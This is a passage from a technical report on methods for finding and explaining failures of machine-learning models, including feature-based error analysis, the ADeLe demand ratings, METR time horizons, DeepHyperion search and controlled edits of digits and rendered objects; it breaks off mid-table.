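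They then calculated an error ratio for each factor by dividing the error rate on images with that factor by the error rate on all images. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For a Vision Transformer with an accuracy of 84%, the ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual type or breed within the class) were between 2.02 and 2.11. The model was relatively good with unusual poses and brightness. Across 2,200 models with different designs and training methods, the weak points were largely the same.

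The agreement between models does not make up for the small number of images, because every model saw the same ones. If a model with 84% accuracy got 13 of the 41 images with multiple objects wrong, its error ratio would be 2.0, but the true value could be from about 1.2 to 2.9. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also break down results by 17 broader categories, such as dogs, vehicles and furniture. With 16 factors, this gives 272 comparisons, and about 14 would be significant at the 5% level even if no factor mattered.

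Mislabelled photographs may explain some of the pattern. ImageNet contains known labelling errors, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the original labels were least accurate for the same factors on which the best models did worst. If someone had labelled a photograph of an unusual dog with the wrong breed, a model that recognised the right breed would be marked wrong. High error ratios for subcategory could then partly reflect mistakes in the test set, which more training images of rare breeds would not fix.

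Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 repeatedly, varying only the strength of one data augmentation, a random change to the training images such as cropping or altered colours. Stronger colour changes lowered the error ratios for colour and brightness but raised the one for pose, which they interpret as a harmful side effect.

Some of this side effect could come from the way the ratio is calculated. Suppose a model misclassifies 60 of 300 images with unusual colours and 140 of 700 others, so that both groups have an error rate of 20% and a ratio of 1. If the augmentation reduces the colour errors to 40 and changes nothing else, the overall error rate falls to 18%. The ratio for the other images then rises to 1.11, although the model still misclassifies 140 of them. To show that an augmentation harms performance on unusual poses, a tester needs the error rate for those images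 as well as the ratio.

### Rating questions by what they demand

The models in both image studies are now out of date, but researchers have since applied the same basic design to language models. Thickness and pose don't apply to questions in a language test, so researchers need other features. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question by how much it demands of whoever answers it. They call their set of rated questions ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

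Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 for no demand to 5+ for the highest. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. A puzzle about a character's false belief might score 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A question with ten easy additions scores higher for volume than a question with one, but no higher for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth feature is the chance that a random guess is wrong, for example 75% for a question with four options.

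Each scale has a written rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions for each. Zhou and colleagues gave the rubrics to GPT-4o, which rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with that consensus, scoring 0.86 out of 1 on average. *DeepHyperion* rates digits in a similar way, but uses a formula instead of a written rubric and a model's rating.

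Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models, whose overall accuracy ranged from 10% for the old Babbage-002 to 84% for OpenAI's o1. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate at each demand level and fitted an S-shaped curve. They defined the model's ability on that scale as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding more hard questions would lower its overall accuracy but not its ability, because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

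The profiles show that larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better on logic, quantitative problems and, less expectedly, modelling minds. The result for modelling minds is based on only about 300 questions that mainly required it.

The demands tend to rise together, so each curve could reflect several of them. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by including a question at a given level of one demand only if none of its other demands exceeds that level. But the other demands can still rise along with that level, so a falling curve for scientific knowledge could partly reflect harder reasoning in the questions at the highest levels.

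### Predicting answers to new questions

Besides sorting errors by feature, Zhou and colleagues tested whether ADeLe's ratings predict success on questions kept out of the analysis. For each language model, they trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the 19 features. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text instead: a random forest given word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for the task.

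They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly gets a higher estimate than one it answered wrongly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Questions kept out of training | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
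| Random questions | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Entire tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Entire benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The demand ratings did no better than the fine-tuned Llama on random questions, but they did better when the new questions came from other tasks or benchmarks. There, the word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, probably because they had picked up the vocabulary of particular tests, which didn't help elsewhere. The estimates from demand ratings were also closer to the observed success rates, with an average error of 0.04 on entirely new benchmarks, compared with 0.12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

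GPT-4o's answers were the easiest to predict on random questions, with an AUROC of 0.88. Since GPT-4o also rated the demands, its ratings might reflect what is difficult for GPT-4o in particular. However, the other two predictors used no ratings and were also most accurate on GPT-4o's answers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Predictions for the strongest models were much less reliable on new benchmarks. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on random questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues blame a lack of very hard questions and the uneven range of demands in the 20 benchmarks. Frontier models have become far more capable since then, which makes the shortage worse. Zhou and colleagues expected this and propose a second set of rubrics for questions now rated 5+. The scales also cover only text, so they do not apply to images or robots.

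Microsoft's article about the work, *ADeLe*, reports "~88% accuracy" in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks. This figure is probably the AUROC, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for these models on random questions in the 2025 paper. AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time but give an AUROC of 0.5. On new benchmarks, the two models' AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.82.

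Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Nature* under the same title, adding an analysis of 20 more benchmarks that other researchers had used to argue about whether language models can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on tests with low demands and below 15% on harder ones. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes this as resolving a long-running debate, since the opposing sides had used tests of very different difficulty. The difference in difficulty explains how their results could differ so much, but not why a model fails above a certain level.

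*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the ADeLe researchers, suggests extending the ADeLe method from what a model can do to what it tends to do (its propensities). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), by other researchers, measures propensities and uses the ADeLe questions and rubrics to describe the demands of a prompt.

### Task length and messiness

The volume scale in ADeLe is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete a task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this time as its main feature for explaining the failures of agents. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. They paid skilled people to do most of these tasks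 and recorded how long the successful attempts took.

The average success rate fell steadily as tasks took humans longer, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in success between tasks. Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve for each agent, much as in ADeLe, and define the agent's time horizon as the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The time a person needs for a task depends on the person as well as the task. In one comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a software problem as the code's maintainers. A task can also take a long time because it has many easy steps or one very hard step, and the time alone does not distinguish these cases.

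To look for other sources of difficulty, Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for "messiness" on 16 properties, such as whether mistakes can be irreversible and whether the environment changes while the agent works. After accounting for task length, one known confounder, agents did about 8% worse for each additional property. But the average score was only 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, so the data provide little evidence about how agents would do on the messiest tasks.

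METR has since run short of tasks that are long enough. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction to METR's analysis that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The problem is similar to the one with MNIST. When an agent completes nearly every task, the few remaining failures give little information about the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

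### Why accurate prediction does not establish cause

A tester can use held-out data to check whether the patterns in a sorted error table are due to chance. If the tester fixes the bins before looking at the held-out data, this check also covers choices that a Bonferroni correction misses, such as bin borders that the tester tried and rejected.

The check is more informative when the new inputs come from a different source than the original ones. In the example of thin and tilted digits, a tester who had noticed only thickness would predict failure rates of 6% for thin digits and 3% for thick ones. These predictions would hold for more digits from the same writers, but if another group of writers tilted a tenth of both their thin and thick digits, both rates would be 2.8%. The results for entire benchmarks are the most informative part of the ADeLe study because a feature that predicts success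 in unfamiliar tests is less likely to depend on a coincidence in the original ones.

However, a confounder can persist in the new data. If thin digits were more often tilted in every collection of handwriting, and the tilt caused the failures, thickness would predict failures everywhere without causing any. Zhou and colleagues write that their method allows "causal" explanation. In their example, a model has an ability of 2 on a scale where the question requires 4, and they attribute its failure to that gap. But questions that require a lot of one ability usually require a lot of others, so the prediction can be right even if the model failed because it lacked one of the others.

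In their results, a predictor with only 6 of the features did about as well as one with all 19. The other 13 may not matter, or they may matter but be correlated with the 6, and predictive scores are not enough to tell which is true. To find out whether a logical demand causes failures, a tester would have to rewrite questions to make the logic easier while keeping the required knowledge, length and wording as similar as possible, and then see whether the model's answers improve.

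## Searching for failures across the feature map

The MNIST test set contains too few misclassified digits to compare parts of a feature map, so testers generate more. An ordinary search keeps altering the most failure-prone input it has found, which tends to produce many inputs that expose the same weakness. Illumination search looks for the most failure-prone input in every cell of the map. Zohdinasab and colleagues built DeepHyperion to apply illumination search to deep learning systems. It uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015.

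### How DeepHyperion fills a map

DeepHyperion needs a version of each input that it can edit without ruining the input. Changing random pixels of a handwritten five mostly adds specks, so the tool first uses Potrace to turn the outline of the ink into Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and control points that bend it. Moving a point changes the outline there but keeps it smooth, and the tool then turns the shape back into a 28-by-28-pixel image. For a road, the editable version is a list of points along the centre line, which the tool joins with a smooth curve called a spline.

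The search has seven steps:

1. DeepHyperion collects valid inputs as seeds. For digits it takes 900 fives from the MNIST test set, and for driving it generates 40 random roads, each with ten points 25 metres apart.
2. It selects the 800 fives or 24 roads that are most spread out on the map, and places them. If several land in one cell, only the most failure-prone stays.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and copies the input in it.
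4. It moves points of the copy by a small random amount. A digit's points must stay inside the image, and a road must fit into the simulated area without crossing itself. If the result breaks a rule or is identical to its parent, DeepHyperion tries again.
5. It runs the system on the new input, measures the features and calculates how close the system came to failing.
6. It finds the cell for the new input. If the cell is empty, or its current input is less failure-prone, the new input takes the place. Otherwise DeepHyperion discards it.
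7. It returns to step 3 until the time runs out.

(The test set has only 892 fives, so at least eight of the 900 seeds must be repeats or come from elsewhere.)

Because step 3 chooses at random, the search doesn't concentrate on one area where the network performs poorly. A five that the network recognises easily is as likely to have offspring as one that it misclassifies.

The measure of closeness to failure in step 5 is called the fitness function. The digit network assigns each of the ten digits a confidence, and these add up to 1. The function for digits is:

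fitness = confidence in the correct digit − highest confidence in any other digit

A positive value means that the network is right and a negative value that it is wrong, so the search looks for low values. For roads the function is:

fitness = lowest value of (w/2 − d) during the drive

Here w is the width of the lane and d is the distance from the car's centre to the centre of the lane. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that drifts at most 1.5 metres from the centre has a fitness of 0.5. If it drifts 2.3 metres, the fitness is −0.3 and the drive counts as a failure.

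To find the cell in step 6, DeepHyperion multiplies each feature value by a factor and rounds down. The factor is the number of cells the tester wants divided by the range the tester expects. If a value falls outside that range, the map grows. DeepHyperion keeps the factor fixed during the search and rescales the map only at the end, using the formula from the start of this report. Changing the factor during the search would move inputs between cells, where they would be compared with different inputs, and DeepHyperion would have to keep every discarded input in case one of them now belonged in the map.

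### One five through one iteration

Suppose the axes are boldness and discontinuity, with one cell for every 10 light pixels and one for every 2 pixels of gap. The factors are 0.1 and 0.5. DeepHyperion picks a five with 81 light pixels and a gap of 3.8 pixels. Multiplying gives 8.1 and 1.9, and rounding down puts it in cell (8, 1). The network's confidence is 0.70 for five and 0.20 for three, so the fitness is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

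DeepHyperion moves a control point slightly, which shortens the top bar of the five. The new image has 79 light pixels and a gap of 4.2 pixels. Multiplying now gives 7.9 and 2.1, so the new five belongs in cell (7, 2). The network's confidence is now 0.48 for five and 0.41 for three, and the fitness has dropped to 0.07.

Cell (7, 2) already holds a five with a fitness of 0.22. The new five is closer to failure, so it replaces the old one, while its parent stays in cell (8, 1). The search may later pick the new five and alter it again. If a descendant gets a confidence of 0.39 for five and 0.52 for three, its fitness is −0.13, so DeepHyperion has found a failure.

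If the five already in the cell had a fitness of 0.03, DeepHyperion would have discarded the new one. It would still have counted the discarded five among the inputs generated for cell (7, 2), and that count later affects the cell's failure probability.

### What the searches found

Zohdinasab and colleagues ran DeepHyperion 30 times for one hour each on the digit five and 10 times for ten hours each on roads. They gave DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs where only one causes a failure, the same time. On digits they also ran DLFuzz, which changes individual pixels to cause errors and raise neuron coverage. They placed the results of all three tools on maps with up to 25 cells per axis.

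DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for each pair of digit features. For rotation and boldness, it led the next best tool by more than 250 cells. On roads, it averaged at least 10.5 failing cells for every pair. It found the most when it paired the car's average distance from the lane centre with the variation in its steering, averaging 53.4 failing cells out of 111.8 filled ones. DeepJanus found about 5 failing cells on the same map.

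The total number of failures per run differed even more:

| System | Tool and features | Failures per run |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepHyperion, rotation and boldness | 7,292 |
| Digits | DeepHyperion, boldness and discontinuity | 2,658 |
| Digits | DeepHyperion, rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |
| Digits | DLFuzz | 111 |
| Digits | DeepJanus | 43 |
| Roads | DeepHyperion, five feature pairs | 140 to 213 |
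| Roads | DeepJanus | 5.2 |

These totals reflect the search more than the network. The network and the time limit were the same in all the digit runs, yet DeepHyperion found six times as many failures with one pair of axes as with another. The number of failing cells has a similar weakness, because a cell counts as failing after one failure, even if the network was right on every other input DeepHyperion generated there.

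The comparison with DeepJanus was also uneven, because DeepJanus reports only a selection of the inputs it generates. When Zohdinasab and colleagues also counted the discarded inputs in the extended study, DeepHyperion still found failures in far more cells of the digit maps. On roads, however, DeepJanus did about as well as the improved version of DeepHyperion for two of the three feature pairs. Testers therefore have good reason to use illumination search to find varied failures in a digit classifier, but its advantage for driving is less clear.

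### DeepHyperion-CS

The improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, changes how the search picks a parent in step 3. DeepHyperion gives every filled cell the same chance, even if the input in it has been picked fifty times without producing anything useful. Zohdinasab and colleagues added a contribution score:

contribution score = offspring that won a place on the map / times picked as a parent

An input picked 8 times with 2 successful offspring scores 0.25. Inputs never picked start at 1, so each gets an early chance. DeepHyperion-CS ranks the inputs by score and favours those near the top. In the experiments, it used this ranking half the time and otherwise picked at random, as before.

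In the extended study, two rules limit how extreme the inputs can become. Every failure gets the same fitness of −0.1, so a misclassified five keeps its cell even if the search finds another that the network misclassifies with more confidence. A mutated digit must also stay within a distance of 2 from the original seed, where distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. If black is 0 and white is 1, turning four black pixels white reaches that limit.

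DeepHyperion-CS found failures in significantly more cells than DeepHyperion for five of the six feature pairs, including all three for digits. The gain was largest for rotation and discontinuity, with over 120 more failing cells and nearly twice as many filled cells. It also found failures sooner for this pair, and the area under its curve of failing cells over time was 65% larger than for the next best tool. The gains on roads were smaller, and the number of failing cells did not differ significantly for the pair of steering variation and curvature.

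DeepHyperion-CS's largest gain over DeepHyperion came partly from the left-tilted end of the rotation axis, which DeepHyperion had hardly explored. DeepHyperion-CS filled much of that region and found many failures there. A blank area on a map may therefore mean only that the search did not reach it.

### Which fives usually fail

Zohdinasab and colleagues calculate a cell's failure probability from all the inputs generated for it, including the discarded ones. They classify a cell as high-failure if this probability is above 0.8 and the lower limit of its Wilson confidence interval is above 0.65.

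Several groups of fives met this rule. On the map of rotation and boldness, thin, left-tilted fives were very likely to cause failures. On the map of boldness and discontinuity, failures clustered among thin, broken fives and some bold ones. Rotation was the least accurate of the three digit metrics, so some of the "left-tilted" fives may not look tilted to a person.

The probability on the map is an average over runs, so a few inputs can have a lot of influence. Suppose a cell receives 2 fives in one run, both of which fail, and 100 in another, of which 60 fail. The average of the two failure probabilities, 1 and 0.6, is 0.8. Pooling the inputs gives 62 failures in 102, or 0.61. The pooled figure is also useful to a tester who wants to know how often the generated fives fail.

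### Failure rates in a search and in use

A cell with a high failure probability among generated fives may account for few of the network's errors in practice. Suppose the probability is 0.9, but only one real digit in 10,000 falls in the cell. Out of a million digits, 100 would land there and the network would misclassify 90. With an overall accuracy of 99.8%, it would misclassify 2,000 of the million, so the cell would account for 4.5% of its errors. Another cell might look almost harmless on the map because its failure probability is only 0.01. But if it held 5% of all digits, it would contain 500 errors, a quarter of the total.

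Inputs in many of the failing cells seem to be rare. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared the cells in which DeepHyperion-CS found failures with the cells that the MNIST training set fills. On average, 128 failing cells contained no training image for rotation and discontinuity, 101 for boldness and discontinuity, and 20 for rotation and boldness. The training set includes 5,421 fives. If one in 1,800 of the fives that people write belonged in a given cell, a set that size would have only a 5% chance of containing none of them.

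Even the 0.9 may be far too high for real digits in the same cell, because the search breeds new inputs from ones already close to failing. For example, ten fives might reach a cell from different parts of the map, and one of them might fail. The search then keeps that five as the cell's entry. Whenever the search picks it as a parent, most of its offspring look nearly the same, land in the same cell and fail too. If 60 offspring land there and 57 fail, the cell has 58 failures in 70 inputs. Its failure probability is 0.83, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.90, so it counts as high-failure even though only one of the ten fives that arrived from elsewhere failed.

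The comparison with the training set suggests that something like this happens. DeepHyperion-CS found failures in 48 cells of the rotation and discontinuity map where the network classified all the training images in the cell correctly. The boldness and discontinuity map had 61 such cells. The network was trained on the correct labels for those images, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how it would handle new handwriting. But the same feature values clearly allow both successes and failures, and a search for failures will overstate their share.

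The intervals are also too narrow because the Wilson formula treats every input as independent. Offspring of the same parent share most of their shape and tend to fail or succeed together. The standard correction from survey research treats n inputs as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where m is the number of inputs from each parent and r is the correlation between results from the same parent.

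Suppose 27 of 30 fives in a cell fail. If the fives were independent, the interval would run from 0.74 to 0.97 and the cell would qualify as high-failure. If they come from three parents with ten offspring each, and the correlation between offspring of the same parent is 0.5, the 30 fives carry about as much information as 5.5 independent ones. The interval then runs from 0.48 to 0.99 and the cell no longer qualifies.

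Repeating the search doesn't fully solve this problem. With 900 seeds, each of the 30 runs starts from nearly every five in the test set. The runs measure how much the results vary with the search's random choices, which is needed to compare tools, but they add no handwriting from new people.

A tester can correct for these biases by using the search only to suggest cells, then measuring each cell's failure rate on fives that people wrote. This could take tens of thousands of digits for very rare cells.

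### Distance from the lane centre

The feature map of turn count and minimum curve radius, both properties of the road, had no region where tests usually failed. Two maps that included the car's average distance from the lane centre did have such a region. One paired that distance with steering variation, and the other paired it with minimum curve radius. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural features may better describe the conditions that lead to failure.

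The result is partly circular, because the car's average distance from the lane's centre includes the moments when it leaves the lane. Suppose the simulator records the car's position 100 times during a drive. In the first 90 records the car is 0.1 metres from the centre, and in the last 10, as it leaves the lane, it is 1.2 metres away on average. The average over the whole drive is 0.21 metres, about twice what it was before the car began to leave the lane. Failed drives would therefore tend to have higher averages even if the car had shown no earlier sign of trouble.

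Steering variation may have the same problem, since a car that is leaving its lane may turn sharply to get back. In the extended study, Zohdinasab and colleagues observe that drives with the same steering variation can succeed or fail depending on the distance feature. We would expect this if the distance feature largely measured whether the car left its lane. A tester could reduce the circularity by measuring both features only up to a point well before the car leaves the lane. If the features still separated successful drives from failures, they might serve as a warning.

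The papers are also inconsistent about what the distance feature measures. Zohdinasab and colleagues define it as the average distance from the centre of the lane, so a car driving near the edge should have a high value. But when they interpret the maps, they write that cars driving closer to the edge have a "lower" value. The extended study describes the feature as how close the car drives to the edges, and Zohdinasab repeats the original definition in her thesis.

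The scale on the extended study's maps runs from 145 to 199 without a unit. If the lane were 4 metres wide and the program recorded the distance to the edge in centimetres, a centred car would score 200, which would fit both the scale and the word "lower". This is only a guess about the program. A reader who relied on the written definition would read the axis backwards and conclude that the car fails when it keeps to the middle of the lane.

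Turn count and curve radius may also have shown no high-failure region because radius separates sharp bends poorly, so roads that the car can barely manage may share a cell with roads on which it always fails. In the extended study, Zohdinasab and colleagues use curvature instead, but all three pairs of road features include a behavioural one, so the study left open whether the shape of the road alone would show where the car fails once the metric is better. The journal article mentions a pair of two structural features, but its own list contains none, and Zohdinasab's thesis describes the pairs correctly.

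### Whether a distorted five is still a five

DeepHyperion assumes that a small change to a five leaves it a five. The fitness function can't test this because it only compares the network's confidence in "five" with its confidence in the other digits. If the search bends a five until it is plainly a six and the network correctly classifies it as a six, the fitness is strongly negative and DeepHyperion records a failure. The mutation rules keep the strokes smooth and inside the image, but do not ensure that people would still read the digit as a five.

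This affects the bold fives with a closed loop, which Zohdinasab and colleagues noted can look like a six or a nine. If people also read them that way, the cell's failure probability includes errors made by the test generator. A developer who added such images to the training data with the label "five" would teach the network to misread sixes.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined how often generated images go wrong in this way. They tested five generators on three classification tasks and asked 220 crowdworkers to judge the results. The generators included DeepJanus, which edits digits as Bézier curves just as DeepHyperion does, but not DeepHyperion itself. They also used two automated validators, which classified 84% of the generated images as valid and matched people's judgement in 78% of cases.

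The share of images that people would accept could differ substantially from 84%. If both percentages applied to the same images, it would be between 62% and 94%. It would be 62% if all the disagreements were images that the validators wrongly accepted, and 94% if people accepted every image that the validators rejected.

Riccio and Tonella also define validity more broadly than this report. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it any label from the task, so a five that has turned into a clear six is valid. They judged separately whether the original label still applied, and found that it was wrong often enough that testers cannot assume it is right. Suppose 84 of 100 generated fives are recognisable digits, but a quarter of those have become other digits. Only 63 are still fives, and a tester should exclude the other 37 before calculating a failure probability.

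Both validators rely on a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns from the same images as the system under test and usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately. One validator, DAIV, sets its limit for rejecting images by comparing normal images with a collection of images from outside the task. The other, SelfOracle, needs only normal images and sets its limit to match the share of them that the tester allows it to wrongly reject, for example 1%.

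Neither approach is well suited to removing invalid inputs from a feature map. A five that has become a neat six is easy to rebuild, so it can pass even though its label is wrong. An unusually thin or broken five may be rejected because it is hard to rebuild, even though people can read it easily. Riccio and Tonella found that the validators had trouble with simple images that looked different from the original dataset but that people still considered valid. Such images probably lie near the edges of a feature map, where a filter would remove real failures along with the invalid inputs. People should look at the images in at least the high-failure cells.

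Generators that learn what realistic images look like might need less checking. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola et al., 2024) compared three kinds on five classification tasks, with 364 human evaluations. The three were variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones), and diffusion models (which turn random noise into an image step by step).

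To make the comparison fair, Maryam and colleagues used the same search with all three models. Each model makes an image from a list of numbers, and the search adds small random changes to that list until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The search uses DeepHyperion's fitness function for digits. If the fitness stops improving, the search doubles the size of the changes. It also keeps the numbers within the range seen during the model's training, to avoid unrealistic images.

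The simple autoencoder was good enough for handwritten digits. For more complex images, such as the photographs in ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that were valid and still matched their labels. This makes them a reasonable choice for photographs, which are hard to convert into a few editable curves. But the 80% figure only compares generators, so a tester would still need people to check what share of the images matched their labels.

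Better generators also don't provide the axes of a feature map. The numbers that the search changes aren't labelled, and changing one can alter several visible properties. A tester would still have to measure thickness or tilt on the generated images, or extract features automatically, as Zohdinasab does with the tool DeepTheia.

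## Changing one property at a time

Sorting inputs by feature compares different inputs, which may also differ in ways nobody measured. In the made-up table of thin and tilted digits, thin digits failed twice as often as thick ones only because more of them were tilted. A controlled edit avoids this problem by comparing each digit with an altered copy of itself. The tester thickens the stroke of a thin digit, runs the model on both versions and records whether the answer changed. If the edit works as intended, only the thickness changes, so both versions share the same tilt, shape and any properties the tester never thought to measure.

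### Counting changes in both directions

After an edit, some of the model's answers go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Suppose a tester edits the 800 thin digits from that table, 48 of which the model misclassified. Half of the 800 are tilted, so the tester also makes straightened copies of those 400. The results below are invented too:

| Edit | Digits | Wrong before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong after |
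|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thicken the stroke | 800 | 48 | 5 | 4 | 47 |
| Straighten the digit | 400 | 40 | 34 | 2 | 8 |

Thickening the digits removes only one of the 48 failures, though a developer who had seen only the failure rates by thickness would expect it to remove 24. Straightening the tilted digits lowers their failure rate from 10% to 2%, the same rate as for upright digits. Tilt was therefore causing most of the failures, while thickness had almost no effect.

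McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such pairs, uses only the digits whose result changed. If an edit has no systematic effect, each change is equally likely to go in either direction. A split of five to four would then be ordinary, but one at least as uneven as 34 to 2 would occur by chance about twice in 100 million trials.

Pairs also require fewer digits than the 11,700 per group needed to tell failure rates of 0.4% and 0.2% apart. If thickening fixed failures on 0.25% of thin digits and caused new ones on 0.05%, the failure rate would fall by the same 0.2 percentage points, and about 5,900 thin digits would be enough to detect the drop.

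The tester has to count both the answers an edit corrects and the ones it spoils, because an edit that corrects 30 digits and spoils 30 others changes 60 answers but leaves the accuracy the same. Editing only the misclassified digits is also misleading because many of them are close to the point where the model's answer would change, so almost any alteration, even a random smudge, will correct a few. The editing program can also affect the image in ways unrelated to the edit, for example by enlarging it and shrinking it again. A fair test therefore compares the thickened digit with a copy that went through the same processing without the thickening.

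### Swollen and broken digits

Castro and colleagues included several edits in Morpho-MNIST, alongside their measures of thickness and slant. To thicken a digit, their program adds a border of ink around the whole stroke, with a width based on the measured thickness, so that the stroke becomes about twice as thick. Thinning removes ink in the same way and reduces the thickness by about 70%. Swelling and fracturing are local edits. Swelling stretches the ink around a random point of the stroke into a blob. Fracturing cuts three breaks across the stroke, each 1.5 pixels wide and at least 2 pixels away from any end or fork.

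They trained four classifiers on unedited digits and tested them on a random mix, in which one third of the digits were unedited and the rest were swollen or fractured. People can still read the edited digits easily. These error rates follow from the published accuracies:

| Classifier | Unedited digits | Swollen or fractured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Fully connected network | 2.0% | 9.3% |
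| Support vector machine | 4.3% | 9.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.8% | 5.3% |

The convolutional network was the most accurate on unedited digits, but its error rate rose about sixfold on edited ones. The nearest-neighbour method, which labels an image according to the five most similar training images, made the fewest errors on edited digits. Castro and colleagues suggest that the local edits change only a few pixels and so hardly affect how similar two images are.

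The digits to edit were chosen at random, so the edits must have caused the extra errors. But the results combine swelling and fractures, so it is unclear whether broken strokes are the problem. Castro and colleagues also don't report how many answers changed in each direction, or how accurately the classifiers read thinned and thickened digits. For thickness, they measured a network's uncertainty instead of its errors. A network trained only on digits with strokes under 3 pixels thick was much less certain about strokes over 5 pixels, although its uncertainty did not jump at the 3-pixel limit. To find out whether thin strokes cause errors, a developer would have to run the published code and count the errors.

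### Rendered mugs and oranges

Photographs are harder to edit than digits, but a 3D renderer can show the same object in a different pose or place. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, used this approach to test a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They collected 3D models of objects from 16 ImageNet classes. Users of their framework choose which properties to vary, such as pose, zoom, background or surface texture, and the software renders the combinations and records the network's predictions.

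Leclerc and colleagues found that the network recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so they suspected that the network relied on the coffee. To test this, they filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee for each viewpoint. The network's prediction was the same for all the liquids at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. More water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and more milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

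Only the liquid changed between these images, so it caused the answers to change. However, the network recognised the mug in only 13.4% of simple views on a white background, so many of the changes may have been from one wrong answer to another.

In another experiment, they covered eight objects with the skins of seven animals, such as zebra and crocodile. Among images that the network had classified correctly with the original surface, accuracy fell by 90% to 95%. Its answers usually matched the animal skin better than the object's shape. Because the experiment started with correct answers, it could only find changes from right to wrong, but the effect is far too large for this to explain. It is less clear whether animal skin in particular matters or any unfamiliar surface would do the same. Testing an object with a different kind of unfamiliar surface, such as a mug with an unusual glaze,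 would help answer this.

Backgrounds also had a large effect, with average accuracy five times lower on a grey pier than in a factory yard. Leclerc and colleagues tried the mug on 408 backgrounds. The network was most accurate with skies, fields and mountains and least accurate with buildings, cities and indoor scenes, although people mostly use mugs indoors. Accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges, so they suggest that clutter makes the mug hard to find.

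The experiment shows that backgrounds matter, but the explanation is again based on a correlation, because cluttered scenes differ from open ones in other ways, such as lighting. The renderer lights the mug with the background image, so a new background also changes the mug's brightness and shadows. To test the effect of clutter alone, a tester could add objects to a single scene while keeping the light on the mug the same.

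### Rules for when a driver monitor fails

In these experiments, the tester has to guess which property to change. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, describe a tool called SEDE that searches for the relevant properties, starting from photographs on which a network failed. They tested it on networks that monitor drivers by recognising the direction of the head or by locating points on the face. SEDE works in four stages:

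1. It groups the failing photographs by the similarity of their attribution heatmaps, which it takes from a layer inside the network.
2. For each group, it searches for simulator settings that produce varied faces with similar heatmaps. The settings include the angle of the head and the position of the lamp.
3. For each of these faces, it looks for one with similar settings on which the network fails, and then for a close neighbour of the failing face on which the network is right.
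4. A program compares the settings of the failing and successful faces and derives rules that separate them.

One such rule is that the network fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34°, at which point one eye is barely visible. Another is that it fails if the head is tilted by more than 60° and turned by more than 30°. Turning the head can also change the correct answer, but the simulator calculates the new label from the settings.

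To test the rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new faces for each one, choosing every setting at random within the range that the rule allows. They compared the network's accuracy on these faces with its accuracy on random faces from the same simulator:

| Network | Accuracy on random faces | Accuracy on faces that match a rule |
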